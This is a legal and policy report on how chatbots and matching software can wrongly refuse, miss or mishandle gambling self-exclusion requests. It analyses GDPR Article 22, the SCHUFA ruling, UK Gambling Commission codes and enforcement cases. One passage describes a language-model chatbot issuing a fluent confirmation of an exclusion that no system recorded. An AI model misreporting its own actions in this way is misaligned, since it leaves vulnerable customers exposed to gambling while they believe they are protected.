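# Human review of automated refusals under the GDPR and the AI Act: the case of gambling self-exclusion

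## What is self-exclusion, and how can software wrongly refuse it?

Self-exclusion is an arrangement in which a customer asks an operator (a company licensed to offer gambling) to bar them from play for a set period, and the operator must enforce the bar. Carran (2025), in *Online Self-Exclusion*, describes it as a binding agreement in which the customer undertakes to stay away and the operator undertakes to keep them out. The gambling industry invented self-exclusion, and many countries later required operators to offer it, typically as a condition of their licence.

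Customers increasingly make self-exclusion requests to software. Chatbots answer the first message, and matching programs compare names and birth dates against lists of excluded people. Both can make mistakes. European and British law give people some protection against decisions made by software alone, but the extent of that protection is mostly untested for gamblers whom a chatbot has turned away.

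### One operator or a whole register

A customer who self-excludes from a single operator has their accounts there closed but can still gamble with its competitors. An exclusion register is a shared list of excluded people that all participating operators must check. Great Britain has GAMSTOP, the Netherlands has Cruks and Australia has BetStop. According to the Primary Care Gambling Service's *Self-Exclusion* page, one registration with GAMSTOP covers every gambling website and app licensed in Great Britain. Retail Times reported that betting shops have a separate scheme, which covers only the premises the customer names.

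A register only lists the people who have excluded themselves, so each operator has to find and block them among its own customers. In Great Britain, operators must update their lists every 24 hours, according to the regulator's *Our most common enquiries from gambling customers* (Gambling Commission). Malta, where many online operators hold their licences, has no unified register for online gambling. Under the rules quoted in the Malta Gaming Authority's *Self-Exclusion Practices in the Online Gaming Sector*, an operator with several brands may limit an exclusion to the brand where the customer asked for it, unless there is sufficient reason to think that the customer has a gambling problem.

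Self-exclusion terms vary. GAMSTOP users choose six months, one year or five years, and the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion in social responsibility* guidance treats six months as the minimum, on the view that people need about that long to deal with problem gambling. Carran found terms elsewhere ranging from 24 hours to a lifetime, though some "lifetime" bans lapse after 5, 7 or 12 years. Some exclusions end automatically at the end of the term, while others continue until the customer acts to lift them. The European Commission recommended a six-month minimum and national registers in 2014, but member states have not followed the recommendation consistently.

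Self-exclusion has grown quickly in Great Britain. GAMSTOP had 466,726 people under exclusion at the end of 2024, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gamstop surpasses half a million UK registrations*, and just over 562,000 a year later. Gamstop (2026) reported that the figure was 614,738 by July 2026 and that more than half of those people had chosen the five-year term. Sign-ups reached a monthly record of 12,236 in May 2026.

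Speed matters because a person who has lost control can lose a great deal of money in one night. In an Australian case, a customer deposited A$96,000 in one evening, starting at about 7:45 pm, and had one dollar left when he stopped shortly before midnight. The first automatic alert went off at 7:52 pm, but staff did not act on it until the next morning, according to the Northern Territory Racing and Wagering Commission's *Decision Notice and Reasons for Decision* (2026). A British customer lost £17,900 within 24 hours of a staff decision to take no further action, according to the Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026). Neither customer had asked for exclusion at that point, so these are not refusals, but the sums give an idea of what a day's delay can cost. Under the Gambling Commission's guidance, a customer who decides to self-exclude should be able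 to do so immediately, even before a trained member of staff is free to talk.

### From message to confirmation

The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion* code requires British operators to let customers self-exclude both by contacting customer services and through an automated process. Either route can use a chatbot. AlienWP's *Australian regulator publishes research on AI use in gambling industry*, a second-hand account of the regulator's research, reports that the Australian bookmaker Sportsbet has a chatbot that handles over a third of customer enquiries with 94% accuracy. An overall figure like that is weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles self-exclusion, because if such requests are a small share of enquiries, it could fail most of them without lowering the average much.

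Suppose a customer writes that she has lost the rent money and wants her account gone. The software first has to identify her request by assigning the message to one of the tasks it can perform, or to none. Developers call this step intent recognition. She hasn't used the word "self-exclude", so the software might treat her message as an ordinary account closure, which she may be able to reverse the next day, or as a complaint about losses, which may get her a bonus.

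Human staff make this mistake too. The Australian customer who had lost heavily in April 2023 told the bookmaker in May that he was content to close his account unless he received better loyalty bonuses. Staff credited A$10,000 in bonus cash. He lost it and permanently self-excluded the same day. The Northern Territory commission found no breach, since he had repeatedly assured staff that he could afford his spending, and on its face the message was haggling. Tech Times UK's *Man Loses $200K on Gambling Apps, Tries to Quit* (2026) reports a similar case. A Canadian man suing two operators says he complained of his losses, threatened to close his account, and received an offer of bonus cash and four ice-hockey tickets. Both companies dispute his claims, which no court has tried. Messages like these are hard to classify, and a chatbot that reads each one in isolation has less information than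 an account manager who can see the betting history.

Once the software has recognised the request, it has to establish who is asking, because an ex-partner or a prankster could otherwise shut somebody else out. But a demand for a passport scan gives the customer time to change her mind or give up. In the first half of 2025, the Malta Gaming Authority sent testers posing as customers to 20 operators and found one that required identity documents before it would honour the exclusion. Maltese operators may not do this, but they may add a single step in which the customer confirms the wish to self-exclude. The British code allows the same step in an automated process. If a chatbot treats an unanswered confirmation question as a withdrawn request, customers who asked to be excluded can remain able to gamble.

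An undated reply template from the bookmaker Pinnacle, *Close account clear gambling problem request*, follows a safer order. Pinnacle stops deposits and betting immediately and only then asks how long the exclusion should last, so a customer who never replies still cannot deposit or bet.

The operator then needs to match the request to every account the customer holds, including one on a sister brand under an old email address. In the Maltese exercise, testers excluded themselves on one brand and then registered on another with similar but not identical details. Three of the 20 operators let them register, deposit and play. Matching against a register can fail in the same way. Evans (2026) reports in *BetStop failures put Palmerbet’s self exclusion controls under scrutiny* that an Australian who joined BetStop in September 2023 kept an open account with the bookmaker Palmerbet for nearly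 18 months, and that Palmerbet accepted bets from the customer on 18 occasions. Evans attributes the failure to inaccurate personal information that Palmerbet held about the customer. The customer had done everything right, and no one had refused the exclusion.

The operator then has to put the block in place, which takes several steps. The British code requires the operator to close the account, return the balance, record the customer's card numbers and take the customer's name off marketing lists within two days. Different systems often handle these steps, and a chatbot may have access to only one of them. The Canadian claimant says the operator Betano kept sending him promotions after he self-excluded in 2024; Betano blamed a "technical error". Free-text requests can also wait in a queue. Two of the 20 operators in the Maltese test had not closed the account 24 hours after an emailed request,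 and the regulator now wants operators to carry out email and chat requests within 24 hours.

The last step is to confirm the exclusion, because the customer needs to know that it is in force and when it ends. A chatbot built on a language model can produce a fluent confirmation even if no system has recorded the exclusion. This is arguably the worst failure in the whole process, because the customer stops trying to self-exclude.

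### Four outcomes to keep apart

The central error is the wrongful refusal, in which an operator or its software refuses, delays or never records a valid self-exclusion request. A missed request is a wrongful refusal in which the system never recognised that the customer had made a request. It is harder to find afterwards because the system logs no refusal. Wrongful refusals harm the customer and often a family that depends on the same money.

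An operator is usually right to refuse, or at least delay, a request to end an exclusion early. In Malta a customer's request to shorten or lift an exclusion takes effect no sooner than 24 hours after the operator agrees, or seven days if the exclusion has no fixed end. One of the 20 operators lifted the exclusion with no wait. Banks also make their gambling blocks slower to switch off than to switch on. The block in Revolut, a banking app, starts at once but can take up to 48 hours to switch off. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5706702*, a customer described closing his account and opening a new one to escape the wait. Software that wrongly lifts an exclusion harms the person the exclusion protects. If it wrongly refuses to lift one, someone whose term has ended, or who never meant to exclude themselves, loses access to a pastime, which is a real loss but seldom an urgent one.

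A matching program can also bar someone who never asked to be excluded, if their name and birth date resemble an entry on a register. They may be locked out and treated as a problem gambler, with no exclusion of their own to cancel. The looser matching that would have caught the Maltese testers increases this risk, which is presumably why the Malta Gaming Authority offers manual review before the first deposit as an alternative to an outright block.

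Finally, software restricts or closes accounts on its own inference, with no request from the customer and no register entry. Sometimes it infers that a customer is being harmed by gambling. British operators must use automated processes to act on strong signs of harm. Petfre, the company behind Betfred's website, paid £900,000 in a settlement with the Gambling Commission, partly because it had no such processes. Dutch operators can notify their regulator of a customer's problem gambling, which the Kansspelautoriteit's *Onderzoek naar de kennisgeving problematisch speelgedrag (Cruks)* describes as the heaviest measure open to them. In other cases, software infers fraud or cheating. The Straight's *Bot betting challenge fails as regulator upholds account closure* reports that an Australian bookmaker closed an account in March 2025 because the betting looked automated. The customer denied using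 a bot, but the regulator sided with the bookmaker. When the inference is wrong, an innocent customer loses access to the account and perhaps to the money in it. The Government of Gibraltar warns that operators often cannot tell a customer what the problem is, even if the customer was the intended victim of the fraud.

These differences matter for human review because a reviewer who leans towards giving customers what they ask for will correct wrongful refusals but will also let people out of exclusions they set up to restrain themselves.

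### The nearest published cases

As of December 2026, no published decision had come to light about a chatbot refusing a self-exclusion request to a gambling operator. The closest is the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6188113*, decided in early 2026, which concerns a bank account. Miss H told Revolut in July 2025 that she was gambling compulsively. She stopped for a time, resumed in October, and then asked Revolut several times to close her account. Each time she received an automated response saying that she first had to clear the balance and have no pending transactions. The ombudsman did not object to the policy itself, but someone who gambles compulsively nearly always has a transaction pending, so the condition prevented closure for the kind of customer who most needed it.

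Revolut offered a gambling block and a card freeze, but nobody told her about them. When she learned of the block in December, she switched it on straight away and stopped gambling. Revolut admitted that it should have told her sooner but argued that it had not caused her losses. The ombudsman disagreed and ordered a refund (roughly £6,850) of her gambling payments from 5 August, minus her winnings, plus interest and £500 in compensation. The ombudsman based the decision on fair treatment of a vulnerable customer, not on data protection law, and did not identify the automated response as a chatbot's.

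Reaching a human does not guarantee a better result. Another Revolut customer told the company on 27 May 2025 that he had a gambling addiction, asked for a permanent block on the cryptocurrency feature he was using to gamble, and at times expressed suicidal thoughts. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5971070*, Revolut passed him between teams that could not help and did not restrict the account until 24 July, and he received £400.

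Press coverage of gambling and chatbots has mostly been about general assistants that point vulnerable users to illegal casinos, which is a separate harm from wrongly refusing self-exclusion. CARE's *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling* (2026) deals with that harm. For the law on automated refusals, this report has to use cases from credit, platform work and recruitment in place of gambling cases.

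### The four sets of rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed. An operator that runs a chatbot on its customers' accounts is normally the controller, even if another firm supplies the software. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, which are made without meaningful human involvement, when they have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

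After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law as the UK GDPR, and for some years the two were nearly identical on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has given British controllers more freedom to let software decide alone, provided that they offer safeguards. These include human intervention, which means that a person reviews the software's decision afterwards if the customer asks. An operator with customers in both London and Dublin is subject to both regimes.

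The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves. It divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a support chatbot to a casino, the company is the provider and the casino is the deployer. A casino that builds its own chatbot is both. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which are those in categories the Act lists. One of these duties is human oversight, which means people can monitor, interpret, override and stop the system. A gambling chatbot does not clearly fall into any of the listed categories.

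National regulators set gambling licence conditions, which explicitly cover self-exclusion, unlike the GDPR and the AI Act. EU law does not harmonise these conditions, so the duties that apply to the same chatbot differ from country to country. In Great Britain an operator that breaches the self-exclusion code risks a financial penalty, the loss of its licence and prosecution.

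## What do gambling licences require when software decides about a customer?

In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission sets the rules in codes of practice attached to operators' licences. Some provisions are licence conditions, and breaching them can lead to the penalties already described. Others only set out good practice, and an operator may depart from them if it can show that its own approach is reasonable in its circumstances or similarly effective. Such a departure cannot lead to a financial penalty, although courts and the regulator may take it into account. For online gambling, the duties to offer self-exclusion (provision 3.5.3) and to act on signs of harm (3.4.3) are licence conditions. Provision 3.5.4, under which a customer should be able to self-exclude immediately, is only good practice.

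### Two ways in

The two routes described earlier come from 3.5.3, in which the Gambling Commission requires customer services "and in addition" an automated process. An operator therefore can't make either a phone call or an automated process the only option. The wording does not settle whether a chatbot may also handle the customer-services route. Staff who deal with customers must know about the scheme and be able to direct a customer to "an immediate point of contact with whom/which to complete that process", and the word "which" suggests that the contact can be a web form or a program. But if a chatbot answers every message and never hands anyone over to a person, both routes are automated, which is hard to reconcile with "in addition".

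The provision requires staff to know about the scheme but has no equivalent requirement for software. It does require operators to put their self-exclusion procedures into effect, so an operator whose chatbot regularly misses requests would struggle to show that it complies. It is less clear whether a single missed request would breach the provision.

The optional confirmation step in 3.5.3 is meant to prevent accidental self-exclusion. Provision 3.5.4 adds other steps. The operator should explain the consequences of self-exclusion, and the customer should then take a positive action to show that they understand the system, such as ticking a box online or answering a direct question by phone. The operator should also encourage the customer to exclude themselves from other gambling sites they use, and tell them about software that blocks such sites. All this could fit on one screen, but a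 chatbot could spread it over a dozen messages, and the customer might give up at any of them.

According to the Gambling Commission, the minimum self-exclusion period should be between six and twelve months, and customers should be able to choose at least five years. They can also extend an exclusion by six months or more at a time. There should be no cooling-off period before an exclusion starts. Customers may choose to come back later if they want to think it over, but a chatbot that tells them to wait goes against this guidance.

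### Can an operator ever refuse a valid request?

Neither provision lists a ground for refusal, and the text rules out some of the likelier ones. The operator must return any balance, so it cannot refuse because the account still holds money. If the customer owes money, the operator may keep a record of the debt but must not keep the account active. A rule like Revolut's, which made Miss H clear her balance before she could close her bank account, would have no basis in these provisions.

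Identity is a better reason to pause, since a request from somebody other than the account holder is not valid. The two provisions do not mention identity checks at the point of self-exclusion. A customer who is logged in has presumably given the operator most of what it needs to confirm identity, unlike one who emails from an unknown address. An operator may also decline a period it does not offer. If a customer asks for a one-month exclusion, the software can reasonably offer a shorter break under another name or a full six months, provided it doesn't end the conversation there. Countries with 24-hour exclusions avoid the problem because, as Carran explains, they do not distinguish self-exclusion from a temporary "time-out".

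An operator therefore has no evident basis for turning away an identified customer who asks for a self-exclusion period it offers. However, the duties to refuse service and close accounts protect a person "who has entered a self-exclusion agreement". If a chatbot files the request as a complaint, the operator could argue that the customer never entered an agreement and that those duties never began. The customer would then have to rely on the operator's duty to give them the opportunity to self-exclude. That is a decent argument, but it concerns the operator's procedures more than the customer's own account.

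The rules for returning to gambling are stricter about human contact. When the chosen period ends, the exclusion should stay in place for at least seven more years unless the customer asks to gamble again. They must ask by phone or in person, not by re-registering online, and then wait one day. The Gambling Commission does not require any assessment of whether the person should gamble again, so the member of staff who takes the call has nothing to decide. The call is only meant to make the customer consider the decision and to start the one-day wait. An operator that logs such calls as human reviews would therefore be mislabelling them.

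It is less clear whether a gambler can end an exclusion early. Carran points out that a revocation may count as valid even where the rules do not formally permit it, and cites a 2015 English case between the Ritz casino and the gambler Al Geabury.

### When the customer has not asked

The Gambling Commission's provision 3.4.3, *Remote customer interaction*, covers customers who show signs of harm, whether or not they have asked for anything. Most of it came into force in September 2022. Operators must monitor customers from the moment they open an account, using at least seven kinds of indicator. These include spending, time spent gambling and "customer-led contact", meaning what customers tell the operator. Systems must flag risk promptly so that staff can intervene, and the operator must match its response to the strength of the signs, up to ending the relationship. If another company supplies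 part of the service, the operator must still make sure that someone monitors the account for each indicator.

Paragraph 11 requires each operator to have automated processes that act in good time on strong indicators of harm, which the operator defines for itself. Where an operator uses such processes, it "must manually review their operation in each individual customer's case" and give the customer a chance to contest "any automated decision which affects them".

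Under the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023), if software immediately blocks gambling, blocks deposits or sets a deposit limit, that measure can stay in place until a member of staff has considered the case and chosen a final action, which may be the same block. If software alone makes a decision with a significant effect, the operator must tell the customer about the decision and the right to contest it. If the customer contests it, a person must carry out a substantive review.

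The guidance is much narrower than the paragraph it explains. The paragraph requires a manual review in every case, but the guidance requires no substantive review unless the customer challenges the decision. The paragraph also lets customers contest any automated decision that affects them, while the guidance limits this to solely automated decisions with a significant effect. The significant-effect requirement may matter less than it seems, because the guidance gives "disrupting customer choice" as an example of such an effect, and most blocks and deposit limits do that.

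Whyte (2023), in *Revised remote customer interaction guidance comes into effect*, written for the gambling law firm Harris Hagan, advises operators that they need a manual review only when a customer contests the decision. Whyte also repeats an older worry of the firm's, that the guidance might not accurately reflect the code. The worry looks justified here, because the code paragraph is a licence condition, whereas operators are only required to take the guidance into account. In June 2026 the Gambling Commission was still quoting the paragraph in full when it penalised an operator. An operator that follows the guidance probably faces little risk of action from the Commission, which wrote it. But the word "substantive" also allows a more cautious practice, in which staff look briefly at every automated block and carry out a full review when a customer objects. Data protection law largely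 determines what a full review must contain.

Paragraph 11 gives much less to a customer whose self-exclusion request goes wrong. It gives customers an express right to contest automated processes that act on signs of harm, which covers a block by software but not a failure to block. The rest of provision 3.4.3 partly fills the gap. If a customer tells a chatbot that she has lost the rent money, her message is "customer-led contact", and the operator has to take it into account even if the chatbot never recognised a self-exclusion request. An operator could also define any such message as a strong indicator of harm. Its software would then have to act at once, and a misread request would still lead to a block.

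### Wiggin's objection

Paragraph 11 borrows heavily from Article 22 of the GDPR, which the law firm Wiggin argues the Gambling Commission misread in *Challenging the logic behind the UKGC's requirement on operators*. The piece is undated but seems to respond to the first version of the guidance, which came out on 20 June 2022, according to Wiggin's *Remote Customer Interaction Guidance*.

Wiggin argues that Article 22 covers only decisions made without human intervention, and questions whether a decision is automated at all if a person has to review every case. It also points out that Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on consent, a contract or legal authorisation, but grants the right to contest only for the first two. Operators that automate because their licence requires it are relying on legal authorisation, so on this view Article 22 gives their customers no right to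 contest the decision. Wiggin concludes that the two sets of rules do not fully align, and that operators should not accept the regulator's assurance of compliance without question.

The Gambling Commission says that paragraph 11 helps operators to automate in line with data protection requirements. Its guidance provides a fairly good answer to the first argument, because it distinguishes between the block and the review, which Wiggin treats as one. Software imposes the block immediately, and a person reviews it later. The later review does not change the fact that software alone stopped the customer from gambling. The argument would succeed only if paragraph 11 required a person to approve each block beforehand, which would defeat the purpose of automating.

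Wiggin's point about the wording of Article 22 is stronger, but less follows from it than the firm suggests. Under the GDPR, a law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards for the people affected, and a right to contest is an obvious one to choose. A licence condition can also give customers more rights than data protection law does, and an operator that lets customers contest a block does not breach Article 22.

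The parts of the objection that still hold are mostly practical. Wiggin advises operators to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data they use, and to explain the automated process and its logic in their privacy notices. Neither the paragraph nor the guidance on it spells out these steps. The firm was also right that the drafting is confused. The 2023 guidance removed the apparent contradiction by requiring review only on request, but this departed from the text of the licence condition. British law on automated decisions has since changed, so an operator can't rely on either side's reading of the old Article 22 without checking it against the new rules.

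### Penalties for acting too late

The Gambling Commission has applied paragraph 11 in two recent settlements, both with operators that had done too little. Petfre, which paid £900,000 in June 2026, had a system that flagged accounts for a safer-gambling review but would not flag the same account again for seven days, whatever the customer did in that time. The customer who lost £17,900 in 24 hours had just passed a deposit threshold. Petfre had contacted the customer and then decided to take no further action. The Gambling Commission also found that Petfre had not clearly defined its strong indicators of harm and had breached paragraph 11 from October 2023 until December 2025.

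Paddy Power Betfair paid £2 million across four licences. Its systems detected signs of harm, but according to the Gambling Commission's *Paddy Power Betfair Public Statement* (2025), the triggers nearly always went off the day after the gambling session ended. One customer deposited £25,000 in 25 days before anyone made contact. Another staked £86,000 and lost £6,000 in a little over two weeks, and in that time received four automated interactions but no manual review.

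A third customer lost £12,300 in five weeks before reaching a trigger. The company tried to contact the customer and failed. It then set a monthly deposit limit of £500 and let the customer carry on gambling. The regulator thought the company should have considered stopping deposits until it had spoken to the customer. More generally, the regulator criticised the company for not considering an immediate block pending contact with a person.

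In these cases, customers kept losing money while the process waited for a person to act. An operator that takes "human review" to mean that a person must approve a block first is therefore likely to get into trouble with its regulator. For self-exclusion requests too, it makes sense for software to suspend the account as soon as a message looks like a request, and for a person to sort out the doubtful ones afterwards. A customer suspended by mistake loses a few hours of play, as long as someone reviews the suspension promptly.

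The two settlements are less informative about the quality of review, because neither contains criticism of an operator for blocking the wrong customer or reviewing a block badly. Petfre had no automated processes for strong indicators, so there were no automated blocks of that kind to review. If most penalties are for acting too late, operators have a reason to set their software to block freely, and more customers will have legitimate complaints about being blocked.

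The regulator also penalises failures in self-exclusion itself. *Gambling Commission fines AGC operator over self-exclusion failings* (Dawson, 2026) reports a £150,000 fine for Holland Park Leisure, which runs adult gaming centres. That case concerns physical premises and has no direct bearing on chatbots.

### Who decides elsewhere

Other countries have different rules on who may put a person on an exclusion register. Carran writes that in many of them only the gambler can start an exclusion. Others let operators or relatives do it, sometimes only with a court order. A Belgian statute bars judges from gambling. The consequences of a breach range from none to criminal liability.

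According to Carran, the European Commission's 2014 recommendation favoured exclusions that gamblers start themselves, and the Commission asked member states to write specific rules for third parties if they found this too restrictive. The Dutch system, for example, gives operators a third-party role by letting them notify the regulator of a customer's problem gambling.

Rules about third parties matter most to people who do not want to be on a register. But a person whose own request for exclusion has gone missing needs a quick way to find out that no exclusion exists. A hearing or an appeal does not provide that, because there is no decision to appeal against.

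### When the data are wrong

Even a well-run register depends on the details that operators send to it. To check a customer against Australia's BetStop register, which opened in August 2023, a bookmaker sends the customer's name, date of birth, postcode, email address and mobile number. The *Investigation Report* (2026) by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) gives a time limit for replies of one second for a single customer and 15 minutes for a batch. In practice, a single check takes about 0.003 seconds on average.

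The register's answer can still be wrong. Bookmakers must send the customer's first and last names exactly as they appear on a government identity document, without nicknames or middle names. If a bookmaker has recorded a self-excluded customer named William as Bill, the register may fail to find him, and the bookmaker's software will treat him as free to bet.

In the Palmerbet case described earlier, a self-excluded customer's account stayed open for nearly 18 months because of inaccurate data. Tupikova (2026) reports that Palmerbet accepted 312 bets from the customer in the last three of those months. The 18 occasions mentioned in other coverage are presumably separate betting sessions or days. The regulator did not fine Palmerbet, which instead gave a court-enforceable undertaking that Evans reports will run for 18 months.

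A right to human review would have done little to help this customer. Palmerbet's software never issued a refusal, so the customer had nothing to contest, and a person with a gambling problem is unlikely to report that the bookmaker is still taking bets. A member of staff who looked only at the result of the register check would have seen no match. To catch the error, someone would have had to compare the customer's details with an identity document.

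Entain, the company behind Ladbrokes and Neds in Australia, had a similar problem on a larger scale. ACMA's *Ladbrokes and Neds breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2026) announced more than 500 breaches, and the investigation report attributes 449 of them to accounts that Entain failed to close. ACMA had examined seven complaints and a sample of 50 customers. It had been writing to Entain since December 2023 about excluded people who held several accounts. Entain did not introduce a "single customer view" to help detect them until December 2024.

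Some customers also try to get around their own exclusion. One complainant joined BetStop at 00:39 on 22 August 2023, and Entain closed the person's two existing accounts by 06:44 that morning. The following March, the same person tried to open a new account, and the register flagged the attempt. ACMA had warned bookmakers that month about people who fail a check and immediately reapply with slightly different details until they pass. It suggested that bookmakers flag anyone the register has already identified, so that changing a detail no longer works.

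Australian law excuses a bookmaker that took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence, but the bookmaker has to produce evidence that it did. Entain argued that the whole industry was still learning how people get around the register during the register's first 12 to 18 months. ACMA accepted that compliance develops over time, but noted that bookmakers had been able to prepare since the legislation passed in 2019. More than a year before BetStop opened, ACMA had told them in guidelines that checking the register before opening an account was unlikely to be enough on its own, and that they also needed a way to make sure a new customer's details were accurate before running the check.

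## When does an automated refusal fall under Article 22?

Apart from the British rule on signs of harm, a customer's right to have a person reconsider an automated decision comes mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR. It gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. If a refusal meets this description, the operator needs an exception that allows it and must offer safeguards, including human intervention. If the refusal is not a decision, is not solely automated, or lacks such an effect, Article 22 does not apply, though the GDPR's general duties, such as fairness and accuracy, still do.

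A chatbot that turns a customer away in the middle of a conversation will usually meet the condition that software alone decides. Having trained staff handle most self-exclusion requests does not change this for customers who never reach them. Binns and Veale point out in *Is That Your Final Decision?* that a system with several stages can have adequate human input in general and still give some people a purely automated result. The other two conditions are harder to apply to gambling.

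### A prohibition, or a right the customer must invoke?

The word "right" in Article 22 could mean that the law forbids the automated decisions it covers unless an exception applies, or that an operator may let software decide until a customer objects. The second reading would give little protection to a customer in the middle of a gambling crisis, who is unlikely to know about Article 22, or to one whose request the chatbot missed, who does not know that there is anything to object to.

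The equivalent provision in the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR was also worded as a right, but it was so little used that *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes it as a "dead letter". The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the national data protection authorities wrote jointly, adopt the first reading for Article 22, treating it as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. They rely on the recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the GDPR. Recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. Scholars still disagreed, and in June 2023 Davis and Schwemer's *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* called the question unsettled.

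Six months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question for the EU in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case. It held that Article 22(1) is "a prohibition in principle" and that a person does not have to invoke it individually. An operator therefore can't defend an unlawful automated refusal by pointing out that the customer never objected.

The judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU, and British law has since moved towards the other reading. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the UK's data protection regulator describes the 2025 Act as replacing a prohibition with "a right of challenge with safeguards". The EU could still make a similar change. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group that opposes the change, reports that the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move Article 22 away from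 a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, seems to have dropped that change. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in May, when the Council's presidency circulated another version (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

### How a credit score became a decision

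The SCHUFA judgment is also the leading authority on what counts as a decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the case gave the CJEU its first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. After SCHUFA supplied negative information about a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden,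 which referred the question to the CJEU.

The CJEU found that calculating the score was itself a decision, although in ordinary language the bank made the decision and SCHUFA only supplied a number. The GDPR does not define "decision", but recital 71 says that one "may include a measure", which the judges took as a sign that the concept is broad. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, the score plays a determining role and affects the person significantly.

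The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that the GDPR requires about such decisions. The bank generally could not supply that information either, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

The German law firm Härting criticised this reasoning when the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, first proposed it. During the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament tried to cover decisions based "primarily" on automated processing, but did not succeed. Härting argues that a decision based predominantly but not solely on a score must therefore fall outside Article 22. Davis and Schwemer, who favour a broad reading, accept that this reading could make the word "solely" superfluous.

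That is a serious objection, but the word "solely" still limits Article 22 after the judgment. The CJEU treated the scoring as an earlier decision in which no person took part; it did not hold that a bank's largely automated decision is solely automated. A score that lenders weigh against other information would presumably not qualify. This is awkward for SCHUFA, because its legal position depends on how its clients use the score, which it does not fully control.

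Regulators have begun to apply the judgment. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority barred the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores for use in automated decisions without the complainant's consent, according to the German blog datenschutz notizen. Hamburg's commissioner drew a wider lesson on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for somebody else's decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

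### When a supplier settles the operator's answer

Gambling operators buy fraud scores, identity checks and chatbots from suppliers. Suppose a supplier gives each new customer a fraud score, and the operator's staff almost always follow it, closing accounts that score above a certain number. On the reasoning in SCHUFA, the supplier has made an automated decision, even though an employee closed the account, and the duties under Article 22 fall on the supplier. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, summarise the ruling in similar terms for credit agencies whose scores lenders rely on heavily.

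This applies only if the supplier is itself a controller, as SCHUFA was. A software company that runs a chatbot purely on the operator's instructions usually isn't one. In that case, the chatbot's decisions are the operator's from the start, so there is no gap in legal protection.

Whether the supplier's score is decisive is a question of fact, so the operator needs figures on how often its staff reach a different result. If staff check identity documents and clear a third of the flagged customers, the score is one piece of evidence among several, but if they clear only one in a thousand, their review appears to add little.

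A match on an exclusion register is more decisive than any credit score, because the operator has to refuse the customer. But matching involves much less judgement than credit scoring, because it only compares two records to see whether they belong to the same person and does not predict what the customer will do. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", so a decision can fall under it without profiling. It is less certain whether simply comparing records is enough, and British and European regulators appear to differ on this.

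### Does applying a fixed rule count?

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. To make a decision, a system has to evaluate or analyse personal information in some way. If it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, the person made the decision.

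The ICO gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and has a machine reject the others. It contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software analyses a tenant's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before allowing or blocking a lease. The lettings software makes a decision because it assesses the person. The ICO's consultation on its updated guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, before a statutory code of practice.

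An example in European guidance is hard to reconcile with this. The Article 29 Working Party treats a speeding fine imposed purely on camera evidence as automated decision-making, even though the process need not involve profiling and the speed limit is a simple rule set by humans.

Article 22's history also counts against the ICO's reading, at least in the EU. The 1995 directive covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct, and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) lists this as a separate condition of the old rule. Article 22(1) doesn't contain those words. Recital 71 still refers to a decision "evaluating personal aspects", and the CJEU repeated the idea when it explained which risks Article 22 guards against, but the court did not include evaluation among the conditions. It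 had no need to decide the point, because SCHUFA's scoring was plainly an evaluation. An automated refusal under a fixed rule can therefore probably be a decision in the EU, but SCHUFA does not establish this.

Parts of the draft are also in tension. The ICO says that designing a system does not count as human involvement in its decisions, because design happens long before any decision about a real person. Yet someone who wrote a rule years earlier can count as having decided every case to which the software applies it. The ICO's examples of legal effects also include determining tax liabilities, which is largely a matter of applying rules. Most turnstiles and password checks would fail the test of significance anyway, which weakens the possible defence that, without a line between applying rules and making decisions, they would all count as making decisions.

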